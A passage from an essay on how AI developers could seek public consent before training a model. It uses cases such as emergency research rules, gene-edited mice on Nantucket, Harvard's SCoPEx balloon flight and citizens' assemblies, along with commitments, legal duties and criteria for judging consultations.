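Real members might well have accepted in return for a share of the payment. The example still shows how a group can speak for people nobody can trace, such as the stranger in the photograph.

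It also exposes a difficulty with opting out. Kyi and colleagues recognise that their scheme reduces individual choice, and suggest letting people opt out of the collective decision. That works for website tracking, since a browser can send a refusal, but it works badly for old photographs, because the platforms would have to find every picture of the person who objects. If they could do that, they could have asked for individual consent. The developer of the call centre model should therefore reserve a consent assembly for material such as web pages, and ask the phone agents directly. The request should go through a union or another independent body, so that employers don't learn who refused.

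### Patients who can't be asked

A 1996 rule lets American doctors test a treatment on unconscious patients without anyone's consent. The current text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, is titled *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. It allows such a study only if the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Doctors must also need to act before they can get consent from someone with legal authority to speak for the patient, and have no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance. The study must offer the patients themselves some prospect of benefit.

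Before the study starts, the researchers must consult representatives of the community where it will take place and the community its patients will come from. They must also publish the plan, with its risks and expected benefits, beforehand and the results afterwards. FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), guidance from the US medicines regulator, adds that telling elected officials is not enough. Researchers should hear from people more likely to become patients, and explain how anyone can opt out beforehand, if the study allows it.

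People disagree about whether this consultation counts as consent. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a handbook for researchers, says that "in essence the community 'consents'". The FDA guidance states that a community cannot consent on behalf of its members. The FDA has the better argument, because the rule gives the community no vote.

Others can refuse. An ethics committee, or review board, must approve the study, and a doctor who isn't otherwise involved must agree. During the emergency, the researchers must try to reach a relative, who can object. Patients who recover can leave the study without penalty. If a review board turns a study down, it must give written reasons, which the sponsor must pass to the FDA and to any other board considering the same or a very similar study. This rule makes it harder for sponsors to seek out a lenient board, and it would suit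 consent assemblies well.

A developer can borrow these safeguards, but not the exception itself. The exception is for emergency patients who can't speak, can't wait and may gain from the treatment. Phone agents can speak, and many of them stand to lose from the model. The developer may feel that it can't wait because a rival is close behind, but waiting would mainly hurt the company.

### Asking islanders before editing the mice

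The islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, off Massachusetts, have some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States. Ticks spread the disease to people, and many ticks catch it from white-footed mice. Biologists at MIT and Tufts University want to edit the genes of these mice so that the mice pass immunity to their offspring, then release enough of them to change the islands' mouse populations for decades.

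*Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) calls the decision a matter of "civic governance rather than informed consent" because no islander could opt out of living among the new mice. In June 2016 the scientists presented several possible designs to about 30 people at a meeting of Nantucket's Board of Health. The next month they presented them to about 100 people at a library on Martha's Vineyard and to that island's health officials. The project's experiments started only after these meetings.

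At the meetings, the scientists asked for a show of hands on whether to make the mice immune to Lyme disease, to ticks or to both. Attendees strongly supported both. The scientists took no vote on whether to use DNA from other species, but in conversations afterwards a smaller majority seemed to want only DNA from white-footed mice. The team adopted that as its aim, although foreign DNA would have made the work faster. The choice also ruled out a genetic technique that would have spread the immunity with far fewer released mice. Residents later pointed out possible ecological effects that the scientists had missed.

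The scientists asked residents much earlier than most developers ask the public anything, and the answers changed the design. But a show of hands among people who came to a meeting about ticks is weak evidence of what the island's residents want. The scientists also weren't neutral about foreign DNA. They liked to ask who had eaten beef that month, then explain that a quarter of the cow genome came from snakes.

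The stronger form of consent is supposed to come later. WBUR (2017) reported that residents had the power to stop the whole project. The chairman of Nantucket's Board of Health, Malcolm MacNab, expected a vote at Town Meeting, where the island's voters decide local questions in person. MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme* quotes MacNab as saying it wouldn't be fair for the board to decide. Even this vote would exclude summer visitors, who multiply the population by ten and get bitten too, because only permanent residents can vote.

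Graziadei (2024) reported in *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket* that by October 2024 the team had created a laboratory mouse that resisted Lyme disease and passed its immunity to its young. The scientists planned to run a trial on a small private island first, for which they needed federal approval. In June 2026, *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* (McGreal, 2026) still described the release as a proposal. Ten years after the first meeting, Nantucket residents have influenced the research but have not yet had to accept or reject the release.

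A developer could copy the two stages by asking people about the design before design work starts and giving them a binding vote later. On Nantucket, the vote can wait until just before the release because edited mice can do little harm to the island while they are caged. Some of the risks of a frontier model begin with training, so for those risks the binding vote has to come before training.

### The Saami Council and the balloon

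International law has a version of group consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, tells governments to seek the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples before approving projects that affect their land. "Free" means given without pressure. The declaration is not a treaty, and governments disagree about whether a refusal has to stop a project. But the people concerned answer through their own institutions. Unlike a lottery panel, these institutions existed before the project, and their members don't owe their seats to its sponsor.

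In 2021 a Harvard team planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna, in the Saami homeland in the far north of Sweden. The flight would only have tested equipment, but in a later experiment, called SCoPEx, the balloon would have released a small quantity of particles high in the atmosphere. The team wanted to learn how such particles behave because a much larger quantity might one day cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

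The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups objected in a letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021). They complained that Harvard had arranged the flight without, as far as they knew, talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Saami. Harvard had appointed an advisory committee to decide whether the project should go ahead, but the committee had no Swedish members and almost all its members were from the United States.

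The Council had no legal power to stop the flight. But the Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to launch the balloon, called it off after talks with experts, Harvard and others, according to AFP (2021). Harvard's committee recommended that no SCoPEx research take place in Sweden until the public there had a say. The scientists accepted this, and lead researcher Frank Keutsch's laboratory, the Keutsch Group, promised to listen closely.

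A former committee member writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that this public engagement never took place. The team suspended its work in August 2023, and Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024. *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official announcement by Shaw and Stock, gave no reason. The Harvard Crimson attributes the 2021 halt to the backlash over the Council's letter but also mentions later setbacks. The objections therefore stopped the flight and probably contributed to the end of the project.

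Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, an article on a campaign site, claims that SCoPEx violated the Saami right to free, prior and informed consent. This is debatable, since a balloon that released nothing would hardly have affected Saami land. The letter itself made a different and much larger demand, that nobody should develop this technology without "full, global consensus on its acceptability". Taken literally, that gives everyone on earth a veto, even over research that might help people in dangerously hot countries.

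The letter's complaint about the order of questions is harder to dismiss. The scientists had argued that no single research project should have to settle whether geoengineering is ethical or who should decide on it. The Council and its allies replied that these questions had to come first. A developer could reasonably say that one training run can't settle whether anyone should build machines more capable than people. But if every developer says this about every run, nobody will face the question until the machines exist.

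One of the lead researchers also drew the wrong lesson from the episode. The former committee member quotes this researcher as saying that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". When people can refuse a project only if they happen to hear about it, its organisers have a reason to keep quiet, as the cloud researchers in Alameda later did. The scientists on Nantucket had less to gain from secrecy because they had already promised to let the islanders decide.

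### What would count as "strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed soon after the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

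The institute complained in its announcement that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent", but the statement itself uses the vaguer term "buy-in". Managers often use that term to mean staff support for a plan management has already made. The statement doesn't specify who would measure buy-in, in which countries, or how much of it counts as strong.

The statement does settle the default, because the ban on superintelligence would stay in place while the public was divided. At present, a company may train any system that no law forbids, even if much of the public objects. If "strong" meant 75%, just over a quarter of the population could maintain the ban against everyone else, including patients hoping for cures that a superintelligence might find. Nobody would have asked those patients whether they consented to wait. The best reply is that people can lift a ban later, but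 may not be able to regain control of a system once they lose it.

Polls are the cheapest way to measure public consent. A reader's comment under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) reports a poll that accompanied the statement, in which only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. These figures are good evidence that buy-in is missing now. They are much weaker evidence of what people would accept once scientists agreed that it was safe, since many of the 64% might then change sides. A later majority in favour would also be fragile. A poll taken the week after an AI system cured a cancer could differ greatly from one taken the week after an accident, so no single result should be enough to lift a ban.

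A referendum gives every voter a say in the decision, after a campaign in which both sides can make their case. Ireland has shown that voters can handle a difficult moral question this way. But the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and China is unlikely to hold a free one. AI companies could also outspend their opponents many times over. Even a clear win may come from a minority of the electorate. If turnout is 60% and 60% of those voting say yes, only 36% of the electorate has agreed.

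A legislature has the authority that the other methods lack. In most countries it would have to pass the ban and could repeal it, and voters can punish it for either. But legislators can approve things that most of their voters oppose, so a vote in parliament would make the repeal lawful without showing that the public supports it. The statement presumably includes the condition about the public to prevent a repeal without that support.

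Members of a citizens' assembly would understand the question far better than most voters, but a yes from 100 well-informed people is far from buy-in by a country that hasn't followed their discussions. An assembly is more useful before the vote, when it could replace "Do you support superintelligence?" with a question about a specific system, such as whether a named laboratory may train it, for which purposes, under whose inspection, and when it must stop. Without those details, people can't give anything like informed consent, however their answers are counted.

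Within one country, a fair test would be for an assembly to set the conditions and the legislature to vote on them, followed by a referendum where the constitution allows one. Polls over the previous year, using wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on, could show whether support was stable. Approval should cover one system and lapse if the developer changes it substantially.

None of this settles who can consent for the world. If every country had to agree, any one of nearly 200 governments could permanently block superintelligence. If a majority of humanity were enough, small countries would have little influence, since China and India alone have about 35% of the world's people. The parliament of the developer's home country can permit or forbid the training, but it can't consent for people in other countries.

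## Committing to act on the answer, and checking that it was done

A developer that won't let a panel stop its project can still promise something smaller, such as a public reply by a fixed date. It should make its promises before the panel first meets, because once the panel has reported, the developer knows which promises would be hard to keep.

### Five commitments, from weakest to strongest

| Commitment | What it costs the developer | How the developer could evade it |
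|---|---|---|
| Publish the question | Almost no money, but rivals learn about the plan | Ask something vague, or ask after deciding |
| Promise a reasoned reply | A few days of the directors' time | Reply late, or "note" a recommendation without accepting or rejecting it |
| Hand the process to an independent convener | A fee, and control over the briefing and witnesses | Pick a friendly convener, or withhold information |
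| Agree in advance what result would change the plan | Possibly a less profitable model | Choose a result that will almost never occur |
| Give up the power to proceed | Possibly the whole project | Train the model under another name or through another company |

When the developer publishes the question, it should also list what it has already decided and say when it will decide the rest. It then can't present a panel's advice on retraining call centre staff as approval of the model that replaces them, though it can still ignore the panel's whole report.

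In a reasoned reply, the directors say whether they accept each recommendation and explain why. For the call centre model, they would have to publish the reply before the chip order becomes binding. They could reject every recommendation, but unions and journalists could compare their reasons with the evidence the panel heard.

An independent convener, rather than the developer, controls the briefing, the lottery and the final report. The developer should pay the whole fee in advance. The contract should let the convener publish without the developer's permission and say publicly if the developer withholds information. Like an evaluator, a convener may hope for more work from the developer, so a union or consumer group should help choose the convener.

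The developer could also promise to train the model that assists staff, rather than the one that replaces them, if most of a 40-member panel opposes replacement. Suppose 70% of the public would oppose replacement after studying it. A randomly chosen panel would almost certainly have a majority against. If the developer had promised to change its plan only when 90% of the panel objected, the panel would reach that threshold only about one time in 400. Vague wording can also let the developer keep its plan, because a promise to reconsider if the panel finds "fundamental problems" lets the developer decide which problems are fundamental.

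The developer needs an agreement with someone outside the company to give up the power to proceed, because directors can usually change their own rules. For example, its contract with the chip supplier could make the order binding only when the convener confirms the panel's approval. The agreement should describe the model by what it can do, as a capability threshold does, and cover the developer's subsidiaries. A public promise alone is weaker because usually nobody can sue over it.

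A developer that asks affected people whether it should build a model ought to agree in advance what result would change its plan. Otherwise it can treat their refusal as just one more opinion. For a smaller question, such as how the model should greet callers, the developer only needs to respond with its reasons.

### What stops companies from going further

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Going public* that the companies' piecemeal efforts to involve the public gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

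Money was one obstacle, because companies have to build relationships with people before they need anything from them, and staff found the benefits hard to quantify. Another obstacle was that nobody was clearly responsible for the work, and those who pushed for it got little recognition. One interviewee suggested that shareholders wouldn't complain if a company never consulted the public at all. Another interviewee said that five years of bad headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

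Companies also had reasons to keep quiet about the consultations they did hold. Their methods might count as intellectual property, and disclosure could bring bad publicity. When interviewees described actual practice, they most often mentioned asking outside experts, rather than members of the public, for feedback.

One interviewee's project had enough money, but the team was under pressure to produce the desired result and was told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. An independent convener with a guaranteed fee could have refused.

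Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is, and three interviewees didn't allow the researchers to quote them. Most of the twelve took part because they already knew about public participation, so the sample probably makes the industry look more active than it was. The interviews also predate most of the large online programmes. Those programmes show that companies will now spend more on public input, but not that they will let it determine whether they train a model.

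Groves (2023), a longer report also titled *Going public*, adds some public examples. In 2018 Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts asked a citizens' jury when it is appropriate to use automated decision systems, but the project had no clear way for the jury's answers to influence DeepMind's research. In 2019 Google set up an ethics board that could not veto the company's decisions. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its whole ethics and society team, the kind of staff who might have organised a consultation.

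### Eighty projects, mostly about the interface

Researchers who call their work participatory don't usually give participants much power either. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI projects in fields such as education and health care, and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them.

All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, for instance how the system explains its results. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's purpose and scope, and only eight took their views on the model itself, such as what it should optimise. The leaders of 74 projects chose the participants. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to find out what people wanted, 57 did so only once.

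None of the 80 projects let people reject AI as the solution. But the reviewers searched for papers about designing AI systems, so they would probably have missed a case where residents persuaded a city to hire more staff instead. Mushkani's collection includes only projects with documented influence, so it is biased the other way, and most of its projects involved people in defining the problem. The share of all AI projects that give people this kind of early say is probably somewhere between the two.

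The interviewed authors blamed deadlines, budgets and targets set by senior managers. They could often discuss how to use AI, but not whether to use it. One wanted participants to be able to choose a product's direction, but was "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course. These obstacles would be greater for a frontier model, because changing course costs far more.

### Participation-washing

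In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's time, knowledge or data, gives them little in return, and then advertises its work as participatory.

"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label or supply data are working, whether or not anyone pays them. A focus group that gives its opinions once is being consulted. Participation as justice requires a long-term relationship in which, as Suresh and colleagues summarise it, communities help to decide whether and how to build a model. The developer of the call centre model might describe phone agents as "partners" because it trained on their recordings, but it would have used their work without giving them a say.

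Practitioners reply that limited input is better than none. One author interviewed by Delgado and colleagues conceded that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that getting closer to what people need is still a gain.

History partly supports this reply. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies involved office workers in designing the technology they would use. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, this brought some benefits by improving the products, but was very unlikely to empower the workers who took part. Similarly, a two-hour session might reveal that the call centre model interrupts people who stammer. Fixing that would help many callers, even if nobody at the session gained any influence over the jobs.

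The reply justifies the session, but not a misleading account of it. A developer can avoid the charge by paying people and accurately describing what they did: "Thirty callers tested the menu for two hours, and we changed the length of the pauses." It invites the charge if it claims in its annual report that it built the model "with the community".

### What people think when a government ignores advice

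Ignoring a consultation may also make people less willing to accept the decision. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested this in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2022) with 3,102 people in Flanders, Belgium. Participants read invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, a panel of 50 randomly chosen citizens had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel.

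*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. Participants first said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each then read about a decision that went against their view. Some read that a citizens' assembly had recommended that decision, some that an assembly had recommended the opposite, and some that there had been no assembly. The table gives the effects compared with having no panel or assembly.

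| | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders, advice followed (7-point scales) | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Flanders, advice ignored | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Ireland, advice followed (scales from 0 to 10) | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Ireland, advice overturned | +0.45 | +0.14, not statistically significant |

Following the advice helped in both countries. Ignoring it did harm in Flanders but not in Ireland, where people still thought the process slightly fairer than one with no assembly. The Irish result fits the 1990 laboratory experiment, in which letting people speak raised fairness ratings even when it was too late to affect the decision.

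The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain this. None of the Irish participants got the outcome they wanted, while some of the Flemish ones did. Irish voters are also used to assemblies, and have seen some of the assemblies' proposals rejected by governments and in referendums. The Flemish sample came from a volunteer panel with too many older, educated men. With one experiment on each side, it's reasonable to treat a backlash as a real risk but not a certainty.

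In the Flemish figures, following a panel's advice raised perceived fairness by as much as ignoring it lowered it. As a rough rule, then, holding a panel raises perceived fairness on average only if the sponsor is more than 50% likely to follow the advice. For acceptance, the threshold is about 54%. Adopting one of two recommendations also seemed to lower the various ratings slightly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, although Van Dijk and Lefevere call this analysis exploratory. Partial adoption is common, and they cite OECD figures in which about half of 55 mini-publics had only some of their recommendations carried out. The risk of partial adoption is another reason to ask one clear question instead of inviting a long list of proposals.

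Both experiments concerned governments, which voters can remove. A developer that profits from ignoring its panel may provoke more anger. Van Dijk and Lefevere describe an older experiment in which one person divided $20, keeping $17 and giving the participant $3. Participants who had been allowed to speak before the split thought that person was less fair than the other participants did. This is closer to the call centre case, where the company would hear from the people who stood to lose and then keep most of the gains.

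### Whether losers accept the result

Arnesen found in two survey experiments, reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, that people are much more willing to accept a decision when they get what they wanted. No procedure will make most phone agents content to lose their jobs. The more modest aim is for people who lose out to think the developer treated them fairly.

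Explaining a decision seems to help people accept it. Esaiasson and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg used a survey experiment and a case study to compare ways for politicians to respond to citizens. Listening and explaining did more to win acceptance than following majority opinion. But this worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention, and those who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe it. A reasoned reply is therefore worth writing even when the answer is no. It should show that the directors understood the objection, for example by repeating the agents' best argument in terms the agents would recognise.

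In Germann and colleagues' experiment, a referendum raised fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2, compared with a decision by parliament. These increases were larger than those from an assembly. A company could similarly let all the call centre workers it can reach vote on the terms of retraining, instead of only the 20 on the workers' panel.

Another approach is to let people hear from those on the other side. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 Americans to vote on three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some participants then explored a map of other people's views, where they could read and hear about the experiences behind those views. At the end, everyone learned that the decision had gone against their stated view.

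Among people who had not been interviewed, those who used the map trusted the process more, by 0.71 standard deviations. They were also more willing to abide by the decision, by 0.34 standard deviations, but this result was uncertain (p = 0.06). Among interviewees, the gain in trust was only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing.

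The experiment also shows how a sponsor could misuse such a tool. The researchers had fixed every result in advance and selected the voices on the map so that their average view matched the result. Participants therefore came to trust a process whose outcome they could not have changed. The developer of the call centre model could produce the same effect if it chose which callers and agents people heard from. The convener should choose these callers and agents instead, and publish how it selected them.

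### What the law requires

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to consult the public before training a model. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and notify the European Commission when a model reaches a set amount of training computation. The Act encourages developers to involve affected people in design, but through voluntary codes of conduct. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

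No statute elsewhere seems to impose a general duty to consult before training, but some older laws come close in particular cases. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires it to assess the impact and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. If the developer wanted to train on recordings of European phone agents, it could have to consult them before pretraining. The duty has large gaps, since the organisation makes the first judgement about whether consultation is appropriate and can cite its commercial interests. It also covers only people whose data is used, so an agent who was never recorded has no claim under it, even if she loses her job to the model.

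German employment law requires employers to consult their employees' elected works council when they plan to use AI in working procedures. A German call centre would have to consult its council before using the model, but by then the developer would have finished training it.

Public bodies have more duties to consult than companies do. Common law sometimes requires English ministries to consult. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites a 2024 US memorandum that told federal agencies to consult the public about uses of AI that affect people's rights. That memorandum, which the government replaced in 2025, applied to agencies using AI, not to companies training it.

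Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought regulation could give companies a reason to involve the public. Two suggested copying the American approval process for medical devices, which involves patients. One warned of a "cat and mouse game" in which companies look for ways round each rule. That risk is a good argument for a short, checkable law. A legislature could require any developer above a certain size to publish the question, use an approved convener and reply in writing before it commits to a training run. Officials could check these steps from dated documents much more easily than they could check whether a company had consulted "meaningfully".

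### A citizens' council for constitutions

Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council would give members of the public a say in the rules a model follows, but its power would depend on the details. If the council could only choose among three drafts written by the company, members might dislike all three. Delgado and colleagues report that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only judge options that someone else has prepared. The council should therefore be able to reject every draft and request another, with a rule for which constitution applies in the meantime. If the company's preferred draft takes effect whenever the council fails to agree, the company has a reason to prolong the argument.

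Abiri objects to such bodies on more basic grounds, using the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board gives reasons for its decisions and can make moderation less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. A constitutional council would have the same limit, since a company that created it would still have decided on its own to build the model. Abiri would place important rules in institutions the public already recognises, explain them in terms people understand, and give anyone affected an impartial review.

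A council could still do useful work while legislatures decide what to do. It would contribute more to early consultation if it also decided whether the company may train models beyond a given capability threshold.

### Checking the promises

A developer can keep most of its promises only after the panel has finished its work. If it agrees to leave out the recordings, pay for retraining and test whether the model talks people out of complaining, these promises fall due over perhaps two years. The developer should publish a register that gives each promise a deadline, a responsible person and the evidence that will show whether it was kept.

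The evidence has to come from people with access to it. Evaluators inside the company could compare the list of training data with the promise about recordings, and a union could confirm how many agents received retraining. The convener should bring the panel back when the chip order becomes binding, at release and a year later, and ask members whether the developer kept its promises as they understood them. The contract should fund these meetings from the start, since a developer that has broken its word is unlikely to pay for them later.

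The developer could make its promise more credible by depositing money with the convener, which would pass it to the affected workers if the developer broke the agreement. If breaking the agreement would save the developer $20 million and outsiders would detect the breach only half the time, the deposit has to exceed $40 million to remove the financial incentive. If better inspection raised the chance of detection to 90%, about $22 million would be enough.

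### Ten questions for judging a consultation

In 2000, Rowe and Frewer proposed nine criteria for evaluating public participation. Five concern whether the public is likely to accept the process, and four concern how well the organisers run it. The criteria don't directly measure how much power the sponsor has given up. Ovadya and colleagues' 2025 "democracy levels" framework for AI organisations helps assess this by ranking arrangements according to how far a democratic process, rather than the organisation's leaders, makes the decisions. The table turns the criteria and the framework into questions and applies them to three real processes. The scores are rough judgements, with 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes.

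| Question | Danish gene technology conference, 1987 | French climate convention, 2019–20 | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did participants resemble the affected public? | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Was the organiser independent of the sponsor? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Did it start early enough? | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Did it influence the decision? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Could outsiders see how it worked? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
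| Did participants have enough time and information? | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Was the task clear? | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Did the method lead clearly from opinions to results? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Was it worth the money? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Did the sponsor give up any power in advance? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Danish conference was held early and cost little, but it is hard to tell how much it influenced parliament because politicians already had doubts. The French convention had the strongest promise behind it, but the president did not keep that promise, which explains the convention's middling score for influence. Anthropic was unusually open about its experiment's method, but it consulted people only after pretraining and asked for only a few minutes of their time.

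Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because an excellent lottery or a well-written briefing can't make up for a decision that the developer has already taken. Someone judging the call centre consultation should start with its timing and how much power the developer has given up. If both scores are zero, the consultation could not have stopped the model, and the other eight questions measure only how well the organiser ran it.
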